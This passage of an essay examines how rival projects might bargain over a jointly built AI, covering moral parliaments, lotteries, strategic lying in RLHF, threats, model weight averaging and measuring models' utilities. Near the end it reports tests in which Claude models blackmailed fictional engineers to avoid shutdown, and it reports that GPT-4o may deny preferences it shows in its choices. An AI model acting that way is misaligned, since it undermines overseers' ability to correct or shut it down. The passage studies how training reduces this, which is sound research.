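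Heitzig and colleagues designed a voting method, MaxParC, that makes the promise part of the ballot. Voters state how much opposition to a compromise they will tolerate before withdrawing support. A's delegates could support the trade only if fewer than 40 percent of voters reject it, and B's only if fewer than 60 percent do. If either side backs out, the other's support lapses and both return to the lottery, so neither gains by cheating.

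In their other method, the Nash Lottery, a computer calculates the bargain. Voters rate the options, and the computer chooses the lottery that maximises the sum of the logarithms of their expected ratings. The researchers prove that only the logarithm divides power in proportion to votes. In the 60-40 example, the Nash Lottery selects the trade with certainty. If A and B had completely opposed aims, it would give A a 60 percent chance of getting its preferred option and B a 40 percent chance.

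In an earlier version of the work, *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) tested the Nash Lottery and MaxParC in over 2.5 million simulated group decisions. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 for the least-preferred option to 100 for the favourite. Average satisfaction was about 67 under four common majority methods, 61 under the Nash Lottery and MaxParC, and 57 when a randomly drawn ballot decided the outcome. Protecting minorities thus lowered average satisfaction modestly, and the two bargaining methods lowered it less than a plain lottery did.

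In the later paper's experiment, a sizable fraction of the human participants preferred MaxParC to ordinary voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule. A stronger AI project would presumably also prefer a rule that favors it. But it has less power to insist than a majority does, since its alternative is a race it might lose.

### The agenda and the default

A parliament's decisions can depend on which issues the delegates consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman, Jenny, who finds two moral theories equally plausible and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The choice about money matters far more under one theory, and the choice about killing matters far more under the other. If she applies Nash's solution to each choice separately,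 she tosses a coin for each. If she considers both choices at once, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it.

A and B would likewise miss their trade if they voted on issue 1 before anyone had thought of issue 2. But an AI with fixed weights reaches the same answer whether it considers the issues together or one at a time, as long as they are independent.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that if the delegates take up narrow questions one by one, they can make a series of decisions that every party considers worse than some other series. Settling everything in one session avoids this, but they also acknowledge that the decision then becomes too complex to work out.

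Rivals who fall back on the lottery have another reason to keep issues separate. With a single draw for everything, B has a 60 percent chance of getting nothing. Separate draws reduce that chance to 36 percent for two issues and 0.6 percent for ten, without changing B's expected result. For this reason, Heitzig and Simmons recommend lotteries mainly for frequent, low-stakes decisions, and remark that few people would toss a coin to decide which newlywed should be the household's dictator. Control of a decisive AI is the kind of decision they meant to exclude. The best arrangement for A and B might be to negotiate over all the issues at once but hold separate draws for any they can't settle.

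With three parties, the order of votes can also decide the result. Suppose three parties have equal seats and rank three plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Party 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Party 3 | Z | X | Y |

In a moral parliament, two thirds of the delegates could prefer plan X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. If they vote by majority on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the outcome. A weighted sum can't produce this kind of cycle, because it gives each plan a single number.

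The parties must also decide what the AI does while the delegates are deadlocked. They can no longer use the race as a default, because by then they have built the AI together. Suppose the AI does nothing until they agree, and that this is no worse for B than losing but disastrous for A. Under the version of Nash's solution that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, B could get its way with 1 seat in 100 if deadlock were bad enough for A. (The extra harm to A from deadlock would have to be more than 99 times what A gives up by letting B have its way.)

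An even coin toss would also be an unfair default. *Towards a New Democracy* points out that it would give a lone dissenter in a large group a 50 percent chance of winning and a good reason to block agreement. In a proportional lottery, a dissenter with one vote in 100 has a 1 percent chance. The lottery is therefore a better default than inaction, majority rule or a coin toss.

### What would the delegates agree on?

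A and B could make many deals besides the simple trade. A might demand issue 1 and an even chance of winning issue 2. That would give A 10.5 and B 4.5, still more than the 4 B expects from the lottery. Nash's solution favours the simple trade when both sides' gains count equally. If A's gain has an exponent of 0.6 and B's 0.4, A also gets about a 9 percent chance of winning issue 2. As before, such exponents count power twice. The 60-40 split alone doesn't determine how hard A's delegates will bargain.

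Newberry and Ord accept that they have described a family of methods. They show that most rival approaches to moral uncertainty can count as parliaments with unusual rules. A weighted sum, for instance, is a parliament in which delegates score each option, the highest total wins, and nobody may bargain or vote strategically. They suggest that fully specifying the best parliament may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

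The *Moral Parliament Tool*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, shows how much the rules for combining worldviews matter. Users fill a parliament with worldviews and divide a budget among 19 hypothetical charitable projects. The program scores every project by each worldview's standards, then combines the scores using the method the user selects. The team modelled a parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and gave about two thirds of the seats to utilitarians.

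The same delegates produced very different budgets under different decision rules. When the largest worldview decided alone, the money went to preventing global catastrophes. A weighted sum divided it between shrimp welfare and AI projects, and ranked-choice voting gave all of it to shrimp welfare. Approval voting and Nash bargaining spread it widely. The team also found it hard to agree on the scores, even though little depended on them. Two projects bargaining over the long-term future would argue much harder, and each would favour the rules that helped its own side.

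### Can AI systems serve as delegates?

A parliament that governs a powerful AI would need delegates who can keep up with it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an AI that simulates delegates for different moral theories and acts on their decisions, but warns that this doesn't guarantee good results for people. Simulating debates also takes time and computing power that an AI wouldn't need if it just added up utilities.

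A more serious problem, seen in experiments from 2025 and 2026, is that AI delegates often fail to represent different sides. In 120 simulated policy debates, *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that AI agents tended to converge on the same option regardless of their assigned values. Using a different small model for each set of values helped. In a child-welfare scenario, it reduced a measure of agreement among the agents' first choices from 70.9 to 46.1 percent. The number of seats B has matters little if its delegates drift towards the same view as A's.

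In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency on a public platform where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate for them. Agents that wrote opinions from memory sounded more alike than those that had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory opened with identical words. Agents hosted elsewhere probably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar. Only 8 of 91 users corrected an opinion their agent had submitted. Rival projects would surely check their agents more often than these users did, though they would also have far more to check.

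The agents on *Habermolt* also rank proposed statements to find one that the group can share. An AI judge found that the winning statements represented the agents well but gave little guidance on what to do. Statements that named particular actions were easier to carry out, but the agents were less likely to recognise them as their own. A and B could similarly endorse a vague principle for a joint AI and still disagree about every decision the AI makes under it.

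Discussion can also change a delegate's position. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) ran two debates on a medical dilemma, each with six AI personas. In the second debate, a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist, and the other four personas reached different final positions than in the first. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models made more utilitarian moral judgments when they deliberated in groups. Kira might welcome delegates who change their minds, since she wants to find the right answer, but a project that sends a delegate to defend its share of the future wants one that can bargain without changing its moral views.

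Training can make agents better at reaching agreement. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, had two copies of a model argue from opposed positions over 1,100 invented dilemmas. The model got no reward if the copies didn't agree within seven turns. The model became much better at resolving conflicts, though shorter turn limits led to many more failures. But the reward for an agreement depended on how well it served a separate ideal, "Collective Agency", not on what each side gained. A delegate trained this way might give up too much to reach a deal.

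Simulation also doesn't solve the problem of people who have no AI of their own. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated participants with data from real public surveys, and its results are evidence against using simulated participants in place of the public in policy decisions.

### Bargaining once and then fixing the weights

Rivals could avoid most of these problems by convening a parliament of human negotiators once, before they build the AI. The negotiators would bargain over a complete plan, with proportional chances as the fallback, and then choose weights that make the AI carry it out. In the 60-40 example, on the original scales, any weight for A between 0.10 and 0.75 produces the trade. The parties would only have to agree on an outcome they both want, not on a fair weight.

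The hard part of Newberry and Ord's single session is that the negotiators would still have to foresee the important issues. A standing parliament could bargain over new issues as they arise, but a party that had already received what it was promised in a trade might refuse to give what it owed in return. With fixed weights, the AI would handle a new issue without reopening the talks, though it might divide the gains in ways the negotiators never expected.

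## Can a party gain by misstating its values or making threats?

A party to a joint AI can often get more by pretending to care most about what the other side wants. In the 60-40 example of projects A and B, suppose there are fixed weights in place of seats and each side's utilities are on a scale from 0 to 100. Issue 1 is worth 75 to A and 10 to B, and issue 2 is worth 25 to A and 90 to B. If both are honest, the weighted sum gives issue 1 to A and issue 2 to B. But A could win issue 1 with far fewer than 75 points, so it can exaggerate how much it cares about issue 2 and still win issue 1.

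| A claims (issue 1, issue 2) | B claims (issue 1, issue 2) | A really gets | B really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 25 (true) | 10, 90 (true) | 75 | 90 |
| 30, 70 | 10, 90 (true) | 100 | 0 |
| 30, 70 | 50, 50 | 25 | 10 |

A gains 25 by lying, and B loses 90. B's best reply is to claim to value issue 1 enough to win it, which leaves each side with the issue it cares about less. Range normalisation stops a party from multiplying all its numbers by ten, but not from moving points between issues.

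The Nash bargaining solution also doesn't depend on the units of utility, but a party can still gain by lying about how easily it is satisfied. Suppose two equal parties are dividing resources, both get nothing if they fail to agree, and each one's utility is proportional to the square root of its share. On a scale where getting everything has a utility of 100, two honest parties each take half and get 71. If one pretends that its utility is directly proportional to its share, Nash's solution gives it two thirds of the resources. The liar's true utility is then 82, and the honest party's is 58.

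Parties can also exaggerate their chances of winning. The welfarists' true chance is 20 percent, which earns them 33.3 under Nash's solution. If they convince the ecologists that it is 30 percent, they get 43.2 and the ecologists get 81.4. If the ecologists believe it is 40 percent, they will sign a deal that gives them 72.7, although they could expect 80 from the race.

When both sides bluff, they may fail to reach a deal, just as overconfident rivals can. If the welfarists claim an alternative worth 30 and the ecologists claim one worth 92, no point on the frontier gives both sides at least as much as they claim to have without a deal.

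### What private information can cost

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under certain conditions, no bargaining procedure can always avoid this kind of loss. Their theorem concerns a seller with a single item and a possible buyer. Each knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are statistically independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure that a sale makes sense. Both parties are indifferent to risk. Under these assumptions, no procedure can meet four conditions at once:

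- the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then;
- each party does best by being honest if the other is honest;
- neither party expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider has to put in money.

If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best procedure that meets the last three conditions produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. This wastes about 16 percent of the possible gains.

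A project that considers giving up its own AI for a share in a joint one is somewhat like the seller, since only the project knows how good its chances of winning are. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a blend of values. Rivals bargain over many issues at once, may dislike risk, and may have no currency that both value. Their chances of winning also aren't independent, because whatever raises one side's chance lowers the other's.

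Rivals can also avoid the problem if some deal is good enough for every plausible version of each side. Suppose everyone knows that the welfarists' chance of winning the race is between 10 and 30 percent. The race is then worth at most 30 to the welfarists and at most 90 to the ecologists, so both should accept a deal worth 31 and 90.4, and neither side has to reveal its true strength. If the welfarists' chance could be as high as 40 percent, no such deal exists.

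### Lying to a model in training

Researchers have studied the same incentives on a smaller scale, in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers the annotators prefer. Annotators who want different things from the model have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how developers combine their judgments. But according to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), methods that adjust each annotator's influence over time still largely assume that annotators are honest.

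Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labellers. One possible answer is worth ½ to each of them, and another is worth ¾ to the first labeller and nothing to the second. A method that maximises total value picks the first answer. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike the quality that the second likes, their reports on it cancel out. The method then picks the other answer, which raises the first labeller's result from ½ to ¾ and lowers the second's from ½ to 0.

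A single liar can provably make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by lying. But with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total, which is half for two parties. This result relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which is separate from the theorem about buyers and sellers. In the worst case, a strategyproof method must either always obey the same person or only ever choose between the same two options.

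Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Their method uses the median of the labellers' preferences on each feature, so someone who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. The method is only approximately strategyproof, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeller provides more data, and the result improves as more labellers take part. This is little help to two rivals, because the median of two numbers is usually defined as their average, which either side can shift by exaggerating.

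Another approach is to charge for influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that trains one model for several groups. Each group reports its size and a *reward model*, a program that scores answers by the group's standards. The company maximises the total score, weighted by group size, with a penalty for changing the original model too much.

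The researchers tested this with the language model Llama-2 7B. In one case, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted high-quality ones. To save computing power, the researchers trained a model for each aim, mixed the models in various proportions, and picked the best mixture. A group could lie by overstating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's preferences from its own. A group gained from either lie when there was no charge.

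Sun and colleagues then charged each group for the loss its participation caused the others. The charge rose with the size of the lie, and honesty became the best strategy in every case they tested. But to calculate the exact charge, the company needs one extra training run per group to find out which model it would have trained without that group. It can save money by using models left over from the main run instead, but it can no longer guarantee that honesty is best. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, though the company may end up paying a group instead of charging it.

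*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) points out that the standard version of these charges is sure to work only if the developers find the exact best model, which no practical training method can do. Such charges also require an objective that is a sum, so they wouldn't work with Nash's product. And rival projects may have no neutral company to collect the money.

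Rivals could avoid charges by drawing lots. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a *random dictatorship*, which works like Amar's random ballot, with each person's chance fixed in advance. Lying can't help, because your report matters only if you are chosen, and then you get whatever you asked for. The paper shows that a single model can reproduce the lottery's average result, exactly or very nearly, by randomizing its answers.

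The lottery encourages honesty but rules out trades, so at 60-40 odds A and B would expect only 60 and 40. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much a random dictatorship can lose in the worst case. The loss is greatest when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose, which is also when a trade would help most. The loss was limited across four sets of real data, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. But in the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which considerations were good or bad and differed in how much they cared, and rivals in an AI race may not agree as much.

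Some ways of collecting feedback give people little reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if labellers always choose the answer they prefer, ordinary RLHF amounts to a vote on each question, and nobody gains by voting against their own preference. A vote shows only which answer someone prefers, so voters can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly curate an AI's outputs and proves that neither can do better by misreporting. But rivals who want to trade have to reveal how much each issue matters to them, and they can exaggerate this.

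### Threats that nobody has to carry out

A party can also change the disagreement point rather than lie about it. Suppose the welfarists credibly threaten to sabotage the ecologists' project if talks fail. The sabotage would cut what the ecologists expect without a deal from 80 to 60. Nash's solution then gives the welfarists 43.8 instead of 33.3, and the ecologists 80.8 instead of 88.9. The welfarists' weight in the joint AI rises from 0.40 to 0.47 without their having to carry out the threat.

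| What each side expects without a deal | Welfarists get | Ecologists get |
|---|---|---|
| Welfarists 20, ecologists 80 (no threats) | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| Welfarists 20, ecologists 60 (the welfarists threaten sabotage) | 43.8 | 80.8 |
| Welfarists 10, ecologists 60 (the sabotage would also hurt the welfarists) | 40.0 | 84.0 |
| Welfarists 0, ecologists 60 (the ecologists threaten to retaliate) | 36.5 | 86.7 |

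The threat works even if carrying it out would halve what the welfarists expect from the race. The ecologists can win back some of their loss by retaliating, but this makes a breakdown in the talks much worse for everyone.

Nash analysed threats of this kind in 1953. In his model, each party first announces what it will do if there is no agreement, and is bound to do it. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then maximise the product of their gains as before. Each party chooses the threat that will get it the best bargain, which may be one it would not want to carry out if talks failed. Without a way to bind themselves, welfarists who would lose 10 points by committing sabotage would have no reason to go through with it.

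*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by Diffractor, describes how threats affect bargaining when the parties can pay each other. Under a rule called the *CoCo value*, they maximise their total payoff and evenly split the gain over a fallback in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. If you have a weapon that you are indifferent to using and that I would pay $1,000 to avoid, I have to pay you $500. Everyone therefore has a reason to invent nastier weapons.

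### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that a party never does worse by having more options. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, its driver does well because the other driver has to swerve. If that car had a steering wheel, the other driver could demand that they take turns swerving, and the first driver would do worse. A rule that resists threats therefore has to give up this assumption.

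One alternative in Diffractor's post is to accept a fallback only if each party would want to carry out its part, given what the other would do. The welfarists could then no longer threaten sabotage that would hurt themselves. But there are often many such fallbacks, and the parties would have to bargain over which one to use. A commenter also objects that an agent free to choose its policy in advance might sincerely choose never to back down. The commenter adds that the scheme doesn't reward honest reports, and that parties might even change their preferences before the talks to get a better fallback.

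Diffractor's later proposal is the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Suppose Bob can choose between a plan worth $41 to him and nothing to Alice, and one worth $20 to him and $60 to Alice. All Alice can do is pay him. Under the ROSE value, Bob chooses the second plan and Alice pays him $21, which leaves him with $41, the same as under the first plan, and her with $39. Under the CoCo value, Bob gets $60.50 and Alice gets $19.50.

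If Bob gains a device that can do $100 worth of harm to Alice and costs him nothing to use, his share under the CoCo value rises to $110.50, and Alice ends up $30.50 worse off than if she had nothing. The ROSE value stays the same, because the most Bob could get by considering only his own payoff is still $41. When both parties have choices to make, the ROSE value averages the results of letting each one commit first.

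The ROSE value's resistance to threats has drawbacks and is incomplete. A party never gets more than the best outcome it could get without payments, however much it helps everyone else. If the parties can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor did not prove that one always exists. Parties can still profit from conditional threats, in which someone does harm only if the other side refuses a demand, but the profit depends on what the threatener stands to gain and no longer grows with the harm.

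The welfarists' threat is to commit sabotage only if there is no deal. In a bargaining problem like this one, a party's fallback matters under Diffractor's rule only when it limits what the other side can demand. The ecologists' fallback does so here, because they would rather race than accept less than 80. If the threat lowers that minimum to 60, the welfarists' result rises from about 34 to about 45. The rule therefore resists this threat no better than Nash's solution does.

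The ecologists could instead refuse often enough to make the demand unprofitable, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested for unfair offers in general. If they consider 33.3 a fair result for the welfarists, they can accept the demand for 43.8 with a probability just under 56 percent and otherwise let the talks fail. The welfarists would then expect slightly less than 33.3, so they would do better to ask for a fair share. But if the welfarists make the demand anyway, the ecologists expect only about 72, compared with 80.8 if they give in. The policy helps the ecologists only if the welfarists know about it in advance and it deters them.

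### Delegates who want others to suffer

Refusing to reward threats doesn't help against someone who isn't bluffing. This difficulty arises in CEV, the plan to build an AI around what humanity would want on reflection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* credits the plan to Yudkowsky. One version settles disagreements with a moral parliament. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg objects that this version gives a person no real influence over what other people want to happen to that person.

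If the delegates don't agree, each has some chance of becoming dictator. Suppose one delegate in 100 speaks for someone who sincerely believes that everyone else deserves terrible punishment. The others value a good future at 100 and the punishment at −1,000,000. Without a deal, each of them expects

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,901

The other delegates should therefore accept almost anything better, even a future of milder punishment worth −5,000. The delegate who wants the most harm has enormous bargaining power, even with only 1 percent of the seats. According to an Arbital note quoted in a review of Cederborg's post, Cederborg is right that this fallback gives "outsized and potentially fatal" power to such delegates, whom the note calls "spoilants".

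Majority rule would take away that power but create a different danger. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly start oppressing 49 percent of the population without loss or risk, so a majority that barely cares about an issue won't vote for something that would cause a civil war. A majority that controlled a powerful AI would face no such risk. Delegates who must negotiate without being sure of winning are more cautious, but that uncertainty also gives spoilants their leverage.

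Cederborg proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to them. Potential victims could then stop the AI from adopting a wish to punish them. Rivals could similarly agree to ignore any wish to harm the other side's people. They would have to decide which preferences count as about someone. The wild animals in Tomasik's example also couldn't use such a right themselves.

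Rival projects face a harder problem than a parliament for all of humanity. The designers of a parliament can choose a different fallback, but if rival projects fail to agree, they may race, and a project that wants to punish its enemies might win. If that project has a 1 percent chance of winning, its rivals are in the same position as the 99 delegates. They could refuse to bargain with it, but they would then have to stop it from racing.

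### When someone carries out a threat

In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that threats could destroy most of the future's value even if people rarely carry them out. Many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and creating something terrible may also take fewer resources than creating something equally good. Suppose 99 percent of resources go to good uses and 1 percent to carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so even a deal that nearly always works could leave a future worse than nothing.

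A threat can also do damage when the victim gives in. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she then uses for things he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. The welfarists in Tomasik's example are vulnerable in the same way, because an opponent could threaten to breed more suffering animals. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

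Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents such threats, or that such a system would be stable. They still recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. They admit that they haven't studied the subject in depth. Little public research exists, partly because people fear that writing about threats will encourage them.

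One proposal from that small literature, by Tobias Baumann, is to give an AI a *surrogate goal*, such as preventing the manufacture of some useless object. The AI would care about this goal as much as about the things an enemy might threaten. The enemy could then threaten to make the object instead of hurting anyone, and little would be lost if it carried out the threat. But this works only if the enemy believes that the AI has the extra goal. It also doesn't stop extortion, because the AI might still make concessions to prevent the object from being made.

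More simply, two rival projects could agree, before they discuss weights, to ignore any change a threat makes to the disagreement point. That would bring the welfarists back to 33.3. The welfarists would have little reason to agree if they alone could make threats, but good reason if the ecologists could threaten them just as effectively.

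## Can a blend be built into an AI and checked by both sides?

Harsanyi's and Critch's theorems describe an AI with the parties' utility functions written into it. Desai and colleagues could build one because FrozenLake is a small game with two simple goals. Nobody can do the same with the systems that companies sell today. A large language model is a *neural network*, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called *parameters*. A computer, not the developers, sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little to bring the model's output closer to what the developers want. No line of the finished program specifies the model's goals, so two rivals have nowhere to enter 0.6 and 0.4 as the weights on their utility functions.

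Training usually happens in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In *fine-tuning*, developers show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning to reward the answers they like. Rivals would have to produce their blend through these indirect methods and then check whether they had succeeded.

### Training on two rewards at once

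The technique closest to Harsanyi's formula appears in Sun and colleagues' example of a company with several groups of users. Developers train one model to maximize a weighted sum of the parties' reward-model scores, minus a penalty for diverging from the original model, which keeps the text sensible.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give A's favourite answer, B's favourite answer or a compromise. A's reward model scores the three answers 4, 0 and 3, and B's scores them 0, 4 and 3. With a weight of one half on each score, the totals are 2, 2 and 3. Under the usual penalty, ideal training makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability times *e* to the power of (total score / penalty strength). The table shows the results for a penalty strength of 1.

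| Model | A's favourite | B's favourite | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Trained on A's reward alone | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| Trained on B's reward alone | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| A coin toss between those two models | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 21% | 21% | 58% |

With the weighted sum, the model gives the compromise answer far more often than a coin toss between two partisan models would. But the penalty keeps the model from fully maximising the sum, so it still gives one of the partisan answers 42 percent of the time. Halving the penalty raises the share of compromise answers to 79 percent, but it also gives the model more freedom to exploit mistakes in the reward models by finding answers that score well and that neither party would like.

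Even ideal training guarantees a high score only on the kinds of questions used in training, and only as measured by the reward models. The parties would also first have to put the two sets of scores on a common scale.

### Averaging two trained models

In a method that takes less computing power, A and B each fine-tune their own copy of the same model and then average the two copies, parameter by parameter. Engineers call this *weight averaging*, where "weights" means the model's parameters, not the parties' weights in the bargain. For a 60-40 deal, each parameter of the joint model would be 0.6 times A's value plus 0.4 times B's. The parties could try other proportions without retraining. Sun and colleagues mixed models in a similar way to save computing power.

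This method isn't guaranteed to work in general, because a network's behaviour isn't proportional to its parameters. A tiny network with two units shows how badly it can fail. Each unit multiplies the input by a parameter and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by another parameter and adds the two results.

In the first version, the units multiply the input by 1 and −1, and the network multiplies their outputs by 1 and −1. This network always returns its input. If the input is 5, the units output 5 and 0, and the network returns 5. If the input is −5, they output 0 and 5, and the network returns −5. The second version has the same units in the opposite order, so it does the same. But if you average the parameters of the two versions, every parameter is 0, and the network returns 0 for any input.

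Copies of one model usually avoid this problem, because their units start in the same order and fine-tuning doesn't move the parameters far. Rival projects with separate models would first have to agree on one starting model, and the side that supplied it would know it much better than the other. Either side could also cheat by training its copy harder. If A's copy ends up twice as far from the starting model as it should, an equal average gives A's changes twice the influence of B's.

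### Reading a model's utilities from its choices

Current AI models may already have something like a utility function, although nobody wrote one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to infer such functions from the choices of 23 language models. They drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models lean towards one letter.

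They then assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies from answer to answer along a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the square root equals 1, a gap of 1 between the means makes the model choose *x* 84 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 makes it 98 percent. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the answers, and the means serve as the model's utilities.

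These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

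The models had some values that no developer is likely to have wanted. OpenAI's GPT-4o in effect traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. Rivals could use this part of the method on a joint model. Each could ask it thousands of questions and work out the rate at which it trades one side's interests for the other's, without relying on the model's own description of its preferences.

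More capable models also had more similar utilities, whichever company had made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training data is the cause. If so, a project's model doesn't automatically start with its makers' values, and each side would have to train its own values into its model.

### Rewriting the utilities

The same researchers then tried to give a model the utilities of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question. To simulate the assembly, they had the language model Llama-3.3-70B play six Americans for each question, with ages, jobs and incomes from census data and a randomly assigned political party. Each of the six voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the vote, and penalized changes to how the model processed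 ordinary text. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

Two rivals could replace the simulated citizens with their own negotiators. But if the negotiators only voted, their votes would show what each side prefers but not how strongly, so the model would miss trades like the one between A and B over their two issues. The rivals would have to calculate the blended utility of each outcome, then train the model to choose outcomes with higher totals.

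The experiment is weaker evidence than the jump to 90.6 percent suggests. All 12,746 questions used pairs drawn from the same 373 outcomes, so a typical outcome in the test had already appeared in about 55 training questions. The model could have learned to rank those outcomes without learning to judge new ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that the model's political bias also shrank, which they take as a sign that the change extended beyond those outcomes. But no real citizens took part, and the simulated ones voted without deliberating.

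A model may also act differently from how it chooses between two written options. When the models could answer freely, for example by naming the one painting they would save from a fire, even the largest picked the option with the highest utility only a little over 60 percent of the time. The retrained small model did so 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6 percent before retraining. A party could therefore get its full share of the measured utilities but have much less influence over the model's behaviour.

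The measurements are also least reliable for the strength of preferences, which a weighted sum depends on. If a model always prefers *x* to *y*, its answers don't show whether the gap is large or enormous. The researchers have to infer the size of the gap from other comparisons and from the assumed bell curve. When a model picks "A" whichever option comes first, they count it as indifferent. Their utilities predict choices better on this assumption, but a habit of picking "A" could also hide a weak preference.

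### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

The parties can't test a joint AI in every situation it will meet, so they need its values to carry over from training to situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic has studied this in its Claude models, some of which had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train such behaviour away.

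They started with about 10,000 invented cases, closely resembling the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal turned down an unethical way to achieve it. Training on these cases lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values and ethics lowered it to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on cases resembling the test didn't improve the model's results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

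Training on material less similar to the test worked better. In one set of conversations, the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test, and the model also did better on an audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. The rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

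A negotiated blend may be harder to teach in this way. A constitution can give reasons for good conduct, which a model can apply to new cases. A 60-40 compromise between hostile aims has no deeper rationale than that both sides signed it, so a model that has seen how the two sides settled a hundred disputes may be unable to work out how to settle the next one. The nearest equivalent to a constitution might be a long document about the bargain that explains what each side wants, what each gave up and how to weigh a new claim.

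Kutasov and colleagues tried using Anthropic's existing reward model to select the best examples of an AI resisting temptation, and it did worse than a language model given simple instructions. They think the reward model poorly captured what appropriate behaviour looked like in that setting. Two parties who combined their reward models in a weighted sum would face this problem with both models.

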